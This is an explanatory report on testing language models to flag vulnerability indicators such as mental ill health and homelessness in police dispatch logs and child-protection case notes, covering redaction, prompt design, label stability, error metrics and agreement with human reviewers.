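# Using language models to flag risk and vulnerability in police and social-service case records

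## What is being sorted, and how errors are counted

Police and social-service staff keep case records, which are free-text notes about an incident, a person or a family. They include logs that control-room operators type during calls, patrol officers' short reports about people on the street, and social workers' notes from home visits. These records often mention that someone is ill, homeless or drinking heavily. Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can pick out those mentions to help with triage, which means ranking cases by urgency to decide which get attention first and which get none. Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, tested language models on reports from Boston Police Department and presented their work as the first such test in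 policing.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Given "The sun is shining", it might continue with "brightly" or "today". Developers then train it further to follow written instructions, called a prompt. For a police log, an analyst might write a prompt that explains what counts as homelessness and requests an answer of yes, no or unclear on whether anything in the text suggests that a person is homeless. The model receives the prompt and the log together, and its reply supplies a label, which is the category that a model or a human coder assigns to a record. A label is a flag when staff see it as a reason to look at a case. An analyst can change the question by rewording the prompt, whereas older text-analysis software usually needed new training or a new set of rules for each question.

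*Data and digital maturity in children's social care*, a survey of English councils by the Local Government Association and the Department for Education (2026), found that 79% of the 110 councils that replied were using AI in children's services, but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services. The 79% covers AI use for any kind of work, so it doesn't measure how many councils triage cases with a model.

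### The records and their readers

Dispatch logs are the least processed records. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes logs from STORM, a dispatch system common in British policing. Operators and attending officers add entries in their own shorthand as events unfold, and several people may update the same incident. Relins and Birks used a model to label a sample of logs from one UK force. The median log in that sample was 181 words long, and the longest was 5,273.

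Officer reports can be even shorter. The Boston reports, which cover street stops and observations, had a median length of 81 words. In one, a woman tells officers that she has a drinking problem, is homeless and hangs around Fields Corner. In another, officers watch a man pacing Dorchester Avenue and approaching pedestrians. He asks the way to a station, then says that he was hoping to meet a girl and possibly have drinks, and that he is in AA (Alcoholics Anonymous). The woman's record is easy to label, but the man's takes some thought, because AA membership points to a drinking problem at some time and the talk of drinks may or may not point to a current one.

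Child protection records build up over months. They start with a referral, a request that social services look into a child's situation. At one English council, the Solihull Children's Services procedure *Contacts and Referrals* has staff record the allegation and its source, the child's condition and whereabouts, and how the referrer knows the family. Contact notes then log each call, visit or email, and an investigation summary sets out the investigator's findings and conclusions. *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million contact notes from one US county, covering roughly 2010 to 2020. The average note had about 157 words and the average case had 128 notes, or about 20,000 words per case. The largest case had 4,831 notes.

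Who reads all this depends on the stage. Norfolk Police's *CCR Prioritisation of Demand and Call Grading* (2026) sets out the route in one English force. Someone with a non-emergency rings 101 and reaches a switchboard worker, who settles the matter, sends it elsewhere, or transfers the caller to a contact agent in the control room. If the matter counts as an incident, the agent opens a log and writes an assessment under the headings of threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement (THRIVE for short). A person is vulnerable, on the definition in use, if their circumstances leave them unable to protect themselves or others from harm or exploitation. The agent should also check earlier calls and any warning markers, then choose a grade:

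| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| A | Emergency |
| B1 | Attendance within 60 minutes |
| B2 | Attendance within 24 hours |
| C | Appointment, or attendance within 72 hours |
| D | No attendance |

The agent can choose B2 over B1 only if satisfied that the caller is not a vulnerable person who needs prompt attendance. If the agent overlooks a line in an old log that shows the caller is vulnerable, the caller could get a one-day response instead of a one-hour response. Any officer or member of staff can change the grade later if they redo the assessment and record their reasons.

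Some police incidents become child-protection referrals. Police made 28% of the 632,800 referrals that English councils received in the year to March 2025, more than any other source, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need*. In Solihull, a supervisor or manager with a social-work qualification decides within one working day what kind of response a referral needs. An assessment usually follows within 45 working days. If staff suspect significant harm, the agencies hold a strategy discussion to decide whether to open a section 47 enquiry, according to Norfolk Safeguarding Children Board's *3.4 Strategy Discussions*. The Children Act 1989 requires a council to make this enquiry when a child may be suffering significant harm. During the enquiry, the agencies decide whether to act to protect the child, as the board's *3.5 Child Protection Enquiries* explains. If an enquiry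 goes ahead, the plan has to allow for a child protection conference within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. The American county has fewer steps. A call screener decides whether to investigate, and a caseworker then decides whether the family should receive services.

### Why agencies want help with the reading

The most obvious reason to sort records automatically is their volume. The UK police logs came from one area of one force over three months, and they held about 1.2 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need two full working weeks just to read them, without labelling anything. In response to a request for figures, Wigan Council counted 18,449 contacts to its children's services in the twelve months to January 2026. Contacts include every call, email and web form, and the person who made the request put the usual ratio at five to ten contacts for each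 referral. Field and colleagues point out that caseworkers struggle to review the notes when they take over a family or face a deadline. Paperwork also leaves caseworkers less time to spend with families.

Agencies also lack basic counts. According to Relins and Birks, UK officers have put the share of their work that involves vulnerable people at anywhere from 40% to 75%. Relins and colleagues cite a 2023 national review of police productivity, which estimated that 5% to 9% of incidents involve mental ill health, and police evidence to Parliament, which put mental health calls at 20% of police time and calls linked to vulnerable people at over 40% of the total. These figures differ partly because they measure different things (incidents, hours, calls) and cover different people. The counting method also matters a great deal. In a review of 15 North American studies, the share of calls involving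 mental disorder was 1% when dispatchers coded the calls, 6% in surveys of officers and 9% when fieldworkers observed.

The dispatchers' figure is lowest, and it comes from the kind of data forces have most of. Control-room staff can attach a marker such as "mental health" to an incident, but the Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre's *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people* (2026) notes that these markers exist to help manage incidents in real time, and that operators apply them under pressure and in different ways. Police contacts told Relins and Birks that a marker seldom changes the immediate response, so busy operators have little reason to add one. The free text recorded alongside it is usually more detailed. Better counts would inform decisions about budgets, training and how far police should attend health and welfare calls at all, which is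 the question behind the national policy Right Care, Right Person.

### Finding a need, grading danger, predicting harm

Counting needs is a more limited task than triage, but it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. For example, the homelessness and drinking of the woman at Fields Corner are both in the text. Whether she was in danger that evening is a separate question, and so is whether she would come to harm within the year.

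Finding a stated need means spotting vulnerability indicators, which are statements in a record that suggest a need such as mental ill health, substance misuse or homelessness. The record contains all the information this task requires, so researchers can test a model by having people label the same records under the same definitions and comparing the results. Even a perfect score shows only that the model finds what the writer recorded, and an officer won't have recorded a problem they never noticed.

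The Norfolk contact agent grades present danger. The agent can question a live caller, but a log preserves only part of that conversation. A close match between a model's grades and the agents' would show only that the model can imitate the agents, including their mistakes. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the model's grades with what officers found when they arrived, or with the grades that experienced staff gave the same incidents after seeing the whole file.

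Risk is the chance that a person will suffer or cause harm later. In the College of Policing's *Introduction to vulnerability-related risk* (2021), vulnerability is a feature of the person, and harm arises when that feature combines with a particular situation. Someone with a learning disability may be at no risk of harm if good support protects them from exploitation. So a label that correctly identifies a need can still be a poor prediction of harm. Only follow-up can test a prediction. Researchers take records that were not used to build the model and check who came to harm over a fixed period afterwards. Even then, much harm is never recorded, and a warning that brings help in time to prevent harm will look like a mistake. Agencies were attempting such predictions long before language models, using risk questionnaires that turn answers to a fixed set of questions into a score.

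### Counting the errors

All three tasks share the same arithmetic. Suppose a control room has 1,000 records, and 50 of them describe the problem. The base rate, the share of records with the problem, is 5%. Each record also has a reference label, assigned by a person or a rule, against which researchers score the model. Suppose the model has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the true cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the other records unflagged.

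| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 found | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 missed | 855 correctly left | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If 50 of 1,000 records have the problem, a model that is right about 90% of the records with it and 90% of those without it gives staff 140 flags, of which 45 are correct. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is therefore 45 ÷ 140, or 32%. The other 95 flags are false alarms, because the model wrongly flags 10% of the 950 records without the problem. The model also misses five true cases, which are among the 860 unflagged records, and staff would have to read about 170 of those records for each one they found. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the model labels 900 records correctly, while a program that flagged nothing would label 950 correctly.

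A different base rate gives a very different result. Of the referrals that English councils received in the year to March 2025, 6.5% led to no further action and 30.8% led to an assessment that found the child was not in need. In the remaining referrals, roughly 630 of every 1,000, the child was in need. With recall and specificity still at 90%, the model would now find 567 of those children, miss 63 and raise 37 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. A precision figure from one agency or stage of the process therefore cannot be applied to another.

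Researchers who compare a model with human coders often report kappa, which measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the 1,000-record example, the model and the reference labels agree on 90% of records, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement because the problem is rare. The reference labels are "absent" for 95% of records and the model's labels are "absent" for 86%. Two coders labelling at random at those rates would both choose "absent" on 81.7% of records and both choose "present" on another 0.7%, which makes chance agreement 82.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.824) ÷ (1 − 0.824), or 0.43.

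Some tools give each record a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other record. An AUC of 0.5 is equal to guessing. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one true case and one other record, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the true case scores higher in 42,750 of them, if no scores tie. AUC does not depend on the base rate or on the cut-off, the score at which an agency decides to act. Two forces could run the same tool on the same records and get the same AUC, but one could miss 5 of the 50 cases and the other 25 because it had set a higher cut-off to reduce the number of flags.

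## How a written record becomes a label

All of these measures start from the model's label. To get a label, analysts must decide what text to give the model, what question to ask and how to combine the answers, and each decision can change the result. Relins and Birks describe their procedure for the UK police logs in enough detail to follow one log through the whole process.

### Preparing the logs

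The force supplied 2,977 logs, one for each incident. They covered three months at some point between 2022 and 2025, in an area that was part urban and part rural. The force didn't tell the researchers which months or which area.

Operators routinely type names, addresses and phone numbers into the free text, so the force had to remove these before it released anything. Relins and Birks did this with a list of words to keep rather than a list of words to delete. The force's analysts ran a tool that listed every word in the logs, and the researchers checked on site that the most common ones couldn't identify anybody. The tool then deleted every word not on the approved list, removing 81,098 of 1,181,029 words (6.9%). This filter almost certainly removes unusual surnames, but it may also remove unusual drug names.

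Relins and Birks then removed automatic system messages and tags, and joined all the entries for an incident into one narrative. They split any narrative longer than 400 words into segments, at a paragraph break where possible and otherwise at the end of a sentence or clause. The model could process only a limited amount of text at once, and 400 words left room for the prompt. Four logs in five were short enough to stay whole. Splitting the other 576 brought the total to 3,850 segments, and the longest log produced 14.

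Here is an invented log of the same general kind:

> Caller from Hendry's Bakery reports male asleep in doorway, won't move. Staff say he is there most nights. Officers attended. Male gave name as Daniel Marsh, said he stopped taking his olanzapine last week and has not been sleeping. Had a can of lager, steady on feet. Moved on, no offences.

Redaction would remove the names of the bakery and the man. It could easily remove "olanzapine" too, because few logs would mention this antipsychotic drug. At 51 words, the log is short enough not to be split.

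### Two prompts for each need

The first prompt contains the log and an instruction to quote up to two passages suggesting that someone in the log has a mental health problem. If the model finds none, it replies with a fixed phrase meaning "no evidence", and the process stops. Relins and Birks set the two-quote limit because in early trials the model filled its limited space with marginal quotes. The limit didn't make the final labels less accurate.

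With the second prompt, the model grades the quotes it has picked out. The grade is "strong" if any quote directly discusses mental ill health, including treatment or medication for it. It is "moderate" if there is no direct statement but mental ill health is the most likely explanation, and "weak" if something else explains the evidence better. The model also writes a short justification, which can help staff check the label against the log, but Relins and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

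The model goes through this separately for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. If it followed the written criteria exactly, the bakery log would come out like this:

| Need | Evidence the model should quote | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | He stopped taking his olanzapine; he has not been sleeping | Strong with the drug name, moderate or weak without it |
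| Substance misuse | Nothing | None |
| Alcohol dependence | Nothing, because the prompt excludes ordinary drinking | None |
| Homelessness | Asleep in doorway; there most nights | Moderate |

With the drug name deleted, the man has stopped taking something, and it could as well be insulin.

The prompts also define each label, not always as a busy reader would assume. The mental health prompt covers past as well as current illness. The substance misuse prompt excludes marijuana, recreational cocaine, and possession or dealing without any sign of use. The homelessness prompt counts any mention of homelessness as evidence, even if it concerns a place or someone who had nothing to do with the incident. Read literally, this means that a log in which officers park outside a homeless shelter contains strong evidence. This definition suits a researcher who wants to catch every reference, but the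 resulting label would be a poor reason to send someone out to a caller. Relins and Birks added many of these clarifications after seeing the model's mistakes on these logs, and they expect that another force or another model would need its own testing.

An incident with several segments takes the strongest label that any of them receives. One clear sentence anywhere in the log is therefore enough to set the label, but a longer log also gives the model more chances to be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly finds evidence in 5% of segments, and that its mistakes are independent. A one-segment log then has a 5% chance of a false label, while a 14-segment log has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Splitting a log could also hide a need that is only clear from several remarks far apart. Relins and Birks think this is uncommon, because officers usually record a need in one brief statement, such as a reference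 to a mental health team. They suspect that splitting produced more positive labels overall, but their equipment couldn't handle longer segments, so they couldn't test this.

### A small model trained on a larger one's answers

The best-known language models run on their developers' computers, so using one means sending it the text over the internet. Relins and Birks couldn't do that with police logs, even redacted ones. Researchers with other confidential records have also avoided these models. *Extracting epilepsy-related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, a study of UK patients' letters, ruled out closed models that need an internet connection because the law protects patients' privacy. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) describes how its researchers used a local model on child welfare notes that can serve as evidence in court.

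An agency that downloads a model and runs it in-house can also keep that exact version for as long as it likes. Relins and colleagues point out that a company can alter an online model without notice, so a force that tested one in January couldn't assume it was using the same model in June.

The drawback is that the model has to be small. A model's parameters are the numbers its developers adjust during training, and models with more parameters generally handle long or subtle instructions better. Relins and Birks had one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which limited them to about 12 billion parameters. They chose the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a family of models that anyone can download from Meta. In the usual 16-bit format, 8 billion parameters would fill the card's memory, so they compressed each parameter to 4 bits, which reduced the total to about 4 gigabytes.

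Llama 3 did not reliably follow the two prompts, so Relins and Birks trained it on the answers of a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is called knowledge distillation. They ran GPT-4o-mini on the Boston police reports, which could safely be sent to an outside company because they are public. This produced 10,000 examples, with 2,000 showing evidence for each of the four needs and 2,000 showing no evidence of any. They then trained a small add-on to Llama 3, called a LoRA adapter, to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's replies, leaving the original model unchanged. Only the replies counted as training targets, because the same instructions appeared in every example and the model might otherwise have learned to recite them instead of classifying. On a deliberately difficult test set, the 8-billion-parameter version did much better than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions.

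The small model therefore learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's judgements about American reports, including any mistakes GPT-4o-mini made, and then applied that training to British logs. Relins and Birks found no errors they could trace to differences between American and British wording. They couldn't rule out that the model would perform differently on unredacted logs, or after training on British ones.

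### Running the same log five times

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely word. The same log and prompt can therefore produce "strong" on one run and "none" on the next. Relins and Birks used a temperature of 0.7 and ran the model on every segment five times for each need, producing 77,000 labels. They wanted the randomness because a label that stays the same across runs is one the model is very likely to produce.

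For each segment and need, they took the most common of the five labels:

| Most common label | Number | Stability over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,104 | Unanimous in the vast majority of cases |
| Weak | 1,549 | Unanimous less often than strong, but the labels tended to stay close together |
| Moderate | 84 | Least stable |
| Strong | 663 | Unanimous in about half to two-thirds of cases, with wide differences in many of the rest |

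The model was consistent when it found no evidence, but much less consistent when it found some. It couldn't reliably distinguish weak from moderate evidence, so Relins and Birks replaced the four grades with three. A segment is labelled "strong evidence" if at least three runs return "strong" and no more than one returns "none". It is labelled "no evidence" if at least three runs return "none" and no more than one returns "strong". All other segments are labelled "uncertain".

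If the bakery log's five mental health labels are strong, strong, strong, weak and none, the result is strong evidence. If the weak label were none instead, the result would be uncertain. Five weak labels would also be uncertain, so the uncertain category mixes records that the model consistently labelled weak with records whose labels varied between runs. A segment with three nones, one weak and one strong is recorded as "no evidence", even though one run found strong evidence.

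A human reviewer who checked a sample of the "no evidence" labels mostly agreed with them, but each label was based on five votes rather than a single run. Relins and Birks warn that a police force that ran the model once and accepted the answer would get both false positives and false negatives, and couldn't tell which labels were wrong.

Voting also has limits, because it does little to stabilize the label on a borderline record. Suppose the label is yes or no and the runs are independent. If the model outputs yes on 90% of runs for a record, the majority of five runs will be yes 99% of the time. If it outputs yes on 60% of runs, the majority will be yes only 68% of the time, so repeating the whole procedure could easily reverse the result.

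### Measuring the instability

In the Boston study, Relins and colleagues ran each report ten times and measured how much the labels varied with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that produced label i, and the sum covers the three labels in that study: negative, inconclusive and positive. Entropy is 0 when all ten runs produce the same label and has a maximum of about 1.58, when the labels are spread evenly. For seven negatives, two inconclusives and one positive, it is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 1.16.

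| Ten runs | Entropy | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 negative | 0 | Negative |
| 9 negative, 1 positive | 0.47 | Negative |
| 5 negative, 5 positive | 1.00 | Inconclusive, because there is no majority |
| 7 negative, 2 inconclusive, 1 positive | 1.16 | Negative |

Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the labels are. An even split between negative and positive has lower entropy than the seven-two-one split, although most people would find the even split more worrying. For the UK logs, Relins and Birks instead counted how many runs agreed, and noted separately whether the labels were one grade apart or more.

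In Boston, entropy was lower for reports where the majority label matched the human one. This suggests that staff could read the records with unstable labels first, but how well this works depends on the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test of seven downloadable models, each run ten times on 100 texts from each of 14 studies. With GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, the label changed at least once for 41% of the texts that had divided human annotators and 11% of the others. With Qwen2.5-14B, from Alibaba, the figures were 6% and 1%. An agency that relied on unstable labels to find its difficult cases would miss most of them with Qwen, because it gave the same label in all ten runs for 94% of the texts that had divided annotators.

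Other researchers have found much more stable labels in case records. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B twice on about 15,000 summaries of child protection investigations from one US state. The two runs agreed on whether there was any substance problem in 99.1% of records, and on particular substances in 92.1% to 97.1%. The same model was much less stable in the seven-model test, but that test used ten runs at a temperature of 1.0, while Perron and colleagues used two runs at 0.2. Naming a drug is also easier than judging how strongly a remark points to a problem.

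A low temperature makes labels more repeatable without making the model any more certain. If the model gives "yes" a slightly higher probability than "no" on a borderline record, a low temperature will produce "yes" nearly every time, and the record will look as clear as any other. Repeatable labels can also be wrong. Perron and colleagues found that only 35% of the model's inhalant labels were correct. In one case, the model labelled a mention of tubes for "inhaling or snorting drugs" as inhalant abuse, although the drugs were cocaine and heroin.

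Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced model updates among the remaining causes of variation. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that prompts with the same meaning can also produce different labels, especially when the task calls for interpretation, and that majority voting only partly fixes this. Relins and Birks repeated each prompt word for word, so their five votes don't measure how much rewording the prompt would have changed the labels.

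### Comparing the labels with the force's own flags

The force already had flags of its own, in the form of the markers that control-room staff attach to incidents. Relins and Birks hoped to use them as an outside check on the model. There were markers for three of the four needs:

| | Incidents with a marker | Of these, no evidence in the text | Of these, strong evidence in the text | Strong evidence but no marker |
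|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 358 | 121 | 141 | 220 |
| Substance misuse | 34 | 11 | 7 | 81 |
| Alcohol dependence | 82 | 30 | 2 | 34 |

The markers and the model picked out largely different incidents. For mental ill health, 361 incidents had strong evidence in the text and 358 had a marker, but only 141 had both, which gives a kappa of 0.31. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this disagreement. For alcohol, 2 incidents had both, when about one would be expected by chance.

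Relins and Birks read some of the logs to find out why, but did not sample them systematically. Many of the incidents with a marker but no evidence were mundane, such as prank calls, dropped calls and traffic incidents. Where there was evidence but no marker, many of the logs contained an explicit mention of a mental health condition, or a description of self-harm, suicidal thoughts or visible intoxication.

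When a record has a marker but nothing in the text to support it, they suggest the operator may have known something from another system, earlier calls or a linked incident at the same address. For example, a dropped call from someone with a long history of crises would show no sign of risk in the log. When the text is explicit but there is no marker, the more likely reason, based on what their police contacts told them, is that busy operators apply markers inconsistently.

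Redaction may also have widened the gap by deleting the word that explained a marker. Differing definitions may have widened it too, since an operator might use the alcohol marker for anyone who has been drinking, whereas Relins and Birks were looking for signs of a drinking problem.

Relins and Birks decided not to treat the markers as reference labels. If they had, 220 of the model's flags for mental ill health would have counted as false alarms, although many of those logs openly described a mental health problem. The comparison is a reason to keep both sources for triage. Markers alone would miss people whose needs are plain in the text, but they can also capture things operators knew and didn't type, which would be lost if a model's labels replaced them.

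### Whose account a case note gives

Child welfare notes leave things out for other reasons. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, analysed 9,719 case notes on 310 families at an agency in the US Midwest. The notes came mainly from a team that helps parents get their children back. The team's staff spend about half their time on documentation, and the agency tells them what to cover. After a supervised visit, for example, they must describe the quality of the interaction, justify the level of supervision and record any concerns. Lawyers and judges may read the notes later, and the agency may need them to defend a decision.

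Saxena and colleagues used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and researchers then work out what each group is about. Much of what they found was logistics, such as arranging visits, driving children to appointments and getting consent forms signed. One topic's typical words included "missed", "reschedule" and "voicemail". Another program rated 87% of the sentences as neutral in tone. A neutral sentence can still leave out the parent's side, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the notes don't contain families' own accounts of what happened.

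In a follow-up study, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) sorted 19 topics from 12,391 notes on 462 families into four groups. Eight topics concerned procedure, such as court hearings, home visits and the search for services. Only four concerned risks in the family, such as substance misuse or past trauma. The exact split partly reflects the researchers' choice of starting words and groups, but it fits the purpose of the notes.

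Some of the notes show how procedure can affect the way a family appears in its record. In one, a mother reports rodents in her home and a landlord who is slow to act. The caseworker presses the landlord, which helps, and then carries out a home safety assessment, which puts the infestation on the family's permanent record. In another, two parents explain that they are missing visits with their son because they are trying to find stable housing, and the caseworker wants documents to prove it. A model that flags poor engagement would detect the missed visits whether or not the note gave the reason, but the reason is available to the model only because the caseworker wrote it down.

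Official templates can have a similar effect. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes service plans that list what a family must achieve, in standardised language that follows ministry guidelines. One goal is for a man "to acquire effective methods for controlling his anger." A model could easily label that as a sign of danger, although the sentence doesn't include what he did, when, or whether he has since changed.

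Saxena and colleagues value case notes for details about families and caseworkers that tick-box forms miss. They used the notes to study how the agency works, but advise against feeding them into software that predicts maltreatment. They argue that investigators' early notes rest heavily on first impressions. Some caseworkers describe a child's mood in detail while others record only the essentials, and inexperienced staff may leave out their own mistakes. In one case, a caseworker who felt uncomfortable about supervising joint visits put them off, which frustrated the parents, and this is known only because a colleague wrote about it. The notes in the study came from a team that aimed to reunite families, so notes by investigators, who have more power over parents, may be more one-sided.

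Their last concern is that notes can go out of date. A caseworker may write that a child is being bullied at school, and by the next month the child may have changed schools. If a model labelled each note separately and the family's file kept the strongest label, as an incident does in the police study, the file would still show the bullying as a risk long after it had stopped.

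## How closely models agree with human coders

A model's label for a case record is of little use unless a careful reader would usually choose the same one. How often model and human labels match depends on the need being labelled and the source of the human labels. Researchers have taken labels from newcomers given a page of definitions, social workers with years of experience, and lists of drug names.

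### Newcomers with a codebook

For the Boston study, Relins and colleagues wrote a codebook of definitions and examples for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They recruited two coders who had never coded incident reports and didn't work with vulnerable people, because experienced coders might rely on what they already knew instead of the written definitions. The study therefore tests whether a model applies a codebook as a careful layperson would. A mental health nurse or an experienced officer might notice things in the reports that both the coders and the model missed.

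The coders separately labelled 500 reports as positive, inconclusive or negative for each need. The researchers settled disagreements, which occurred in about 10% of reports for mental ill health and homelessness, 11% for alcohol dependence and 24% for substance misuse. Since two people using the same definitions disagreed about substance misuse in nearly a quarter of the reports, another person would probably agree with some of the model's "errors" on that need.

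Relins and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. They compared a prompt that repeated the codebook definitions word for word with a shorter custom prompt, which they had rewritten several times after looking at the models' mistakes on other reports. They gave GPT-4o only the codebook prompt, partly because refining a custom one would have been expensive. For each report, they used the majority label from ten runs. They counted "inconclusive" as positive when calculating precision and recall, so a flag meant at least possible evidence of the need.

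Recall was above 0.8 for nearly every combination of model and prompt, and often above 0.9. Precision was weaker, especially for the smallest model with the codebook prompt. Its F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was below 0.4 for mental ill health and alcohol dependence. If recall is 90%, an F1 of 0.4 means that precision is about 26%, so roughly three out of four flags are wrong. The custom prompt improved the small model a great deal:

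| | F1, Llama 8B with custom prompt | F1, GPT-4o with codebook prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Substance misuse | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Alcohol dependence | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Homelessness | 0.75 | 0.71 |

At 90% recall, the scores in this table correspond to precision of between 43% and 74%.

In most disagreements, the model chose "inconclusive" where the humans had chosen "negative". GPT-4o did this for substance misuse in 48 of the 500 reports. Relins and colleagues also read the reports on which the 8-billion-parameter model, using the custom prompt, had disagreed with the coders about substance misuse. In these reports, the model often treated nervous or erratic behaviour as a sign of drug use. It also sometimes cited drinking as evidence of drug misuse, although the prompt told it to ignore alcohol.

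The models did best on reports where the need they were checking for was absent. When GPT-4o answered "negative" in all ten runs, the human label was also negative every time for mental ill health, and about 99% of the time for each of the other three needs. These unanimous negatives covered between 49% and 63% of the reports, depending on the need. The small Llama model with the custom prompt matched the human label on 95% to 99% of its unanimous negatives. Unanimous positives were less reliable and much rarer. GPT-4o's unanimous positives matched the human label about 90% of the time for homelessness and substance misuse, but they covered only 11% and 6% of reports, respectively. Relins and colleagues suggest letting the model screen out the clear negatives so that people can read the rest.

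The 99% is the share of negative labels that are correct, which will be high whenever the need is rare, so it doesn't mean that such a screen would miss only 1% of people in need. Recall is the relevant measure, but the way the researchers chose the 500 reports probably made recall look better than it would be in ordinary use. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama label 4,000 random reports. For each need, they then picked about 100 reports that it had labelled positive or inconclusive, and they added 100 that it had labelled negative. Reports with possible evidence were therefore far more common in the test than in the full set, where the custom prompts usually labelled more than 90% as negative.

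A sample can overstate a model's recall if researchers check a larger share of flagged reports than unflagged ones. Suppose a model flags 200 of 4,000 reports for one need. Researchers check 100 of the flagged reports and find 60 true cases, then check 400 of the 3,800 unflagged reports and find 6. Recall in their sample is 60 ÷ 66, or 91%. At the same rates, the model would have found about 120 true cases in the full set and missed about 57, so its recall would be only 68%, even though 98.5% of its negative labels were correct.

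### Checking labels the model has already assigned

Labelling hundreds of records from scratch is slow, so researchers often have someone check the model's labels instead. Relins and Birks did this for the UK police logs. One reviewer read 250 segments, which included a large number that the model had labelled "uncertain". For each need, the reviewer agreed with the model's label, moved it up or down, or marked the model's evidence as irrelevant. The reviewer agreed with this many of the labels:

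| | No evidence | Uncertain | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 126 of 131 | 9 of 62 | 57 of 57 |
| Substance misuse | 165 of 166 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 34 |
| Alcohol dependence | 169 of 170 | 27 of 54 | 25 of 26 |
| Homelessness | 171 of 171 | 5 of 50 | 29 of 29 |

As in Boston, the model was good at recognising records with nothing to find. Its "strong evidence" labels were also nearly always right, except for substance misuse, where the reviewer rejected or lowered 18 of the 34 labels. In some of those logs, the model had treated a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem. In others, it had confused drinking with drug use, as also happened in Boston.

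The "uncertain" labels were mostly wrong. The model treated almost any mention of someone being away from home as possible homelessness, including hotel stays, hospital stays and missing person reports. It also treated hospital visits as a sign of mental ill health when nothing else in the log suggested it. For homelessness, 43 of the 50 uncertain labels were too strong or had no relevant evidence. For mental ill health, the reviewer lowered or rejected 37 of the 62 uncertain labels but raised 16 to "strong evidence". A force that ignored all uncertain labels would avoid many false alarms about homelessness, but it would also overlook people whose mental ill health was plain from the log.

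Relins and Birks then used the review to correct their estimates of how common each need was. They resampled the 250 reviewed segments 10,000 times. Each time, they worked out how often the reviewer had changed each label and applied those rates to all 3,850 segments. The share of incidents with any evidence of the need fell in every category:

| | Before correction | After correction | 95% confidence interval |
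|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

This kind of correction can fix a total but not the individual labels. The model flagged possible homelessness in 290 incidents, and the corrected estimate is 87, but the calculation doesn't identify which 87. Relins and Birks therefore argue against using the labels to triage individual cases.

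The reviewer could see the model's label, and people who see an answer first may accept it when they are unsure, so the agreement figures are probably higher than they would be if the reviewer had labelled the segments blind. There was also no second reviewer to compare with. Relins and Birks reply that many of the errors were obvious, since any competent reader would notice that a hotel guest isn't homeless, and that the corrections overwhelmingly went in one direction. This is a good reason to trust that the false alarms the reviewer found were real errors. It is less reassuring about missed cases, because a reviewer who sees that the model found no evidence in a log may read it less closely.

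Perron and colleagues used a similar method for drugs and alcohol in child protection summaries. An expert reviewer checked 100 of the model's labels for each of several substances against the full text. All the alcohol and opioid labels were correct, as were 99 of the cannabis, 99 of the stimulant and 92 of the sedative labels. Only 56% of the hallucinogen labels were correct. In one record, someone had used acid to break down crack cocaine for injection, and the model misread "acid" as LSD.

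The kappa values for the five successful categories were between 0.94 and 1.00, but the choice of records made high values easier to reach. For each substance, the comparison combined 100 records that the model had labelled positive with 200 in which it had named no substance. It left out records in which the model had named only a different substance. If a record mentioned both alcohol and heroin and the model labelled only the alcohol, the heroin comparison would have excluded that record and missed the error. Perron and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the model missed each substance.

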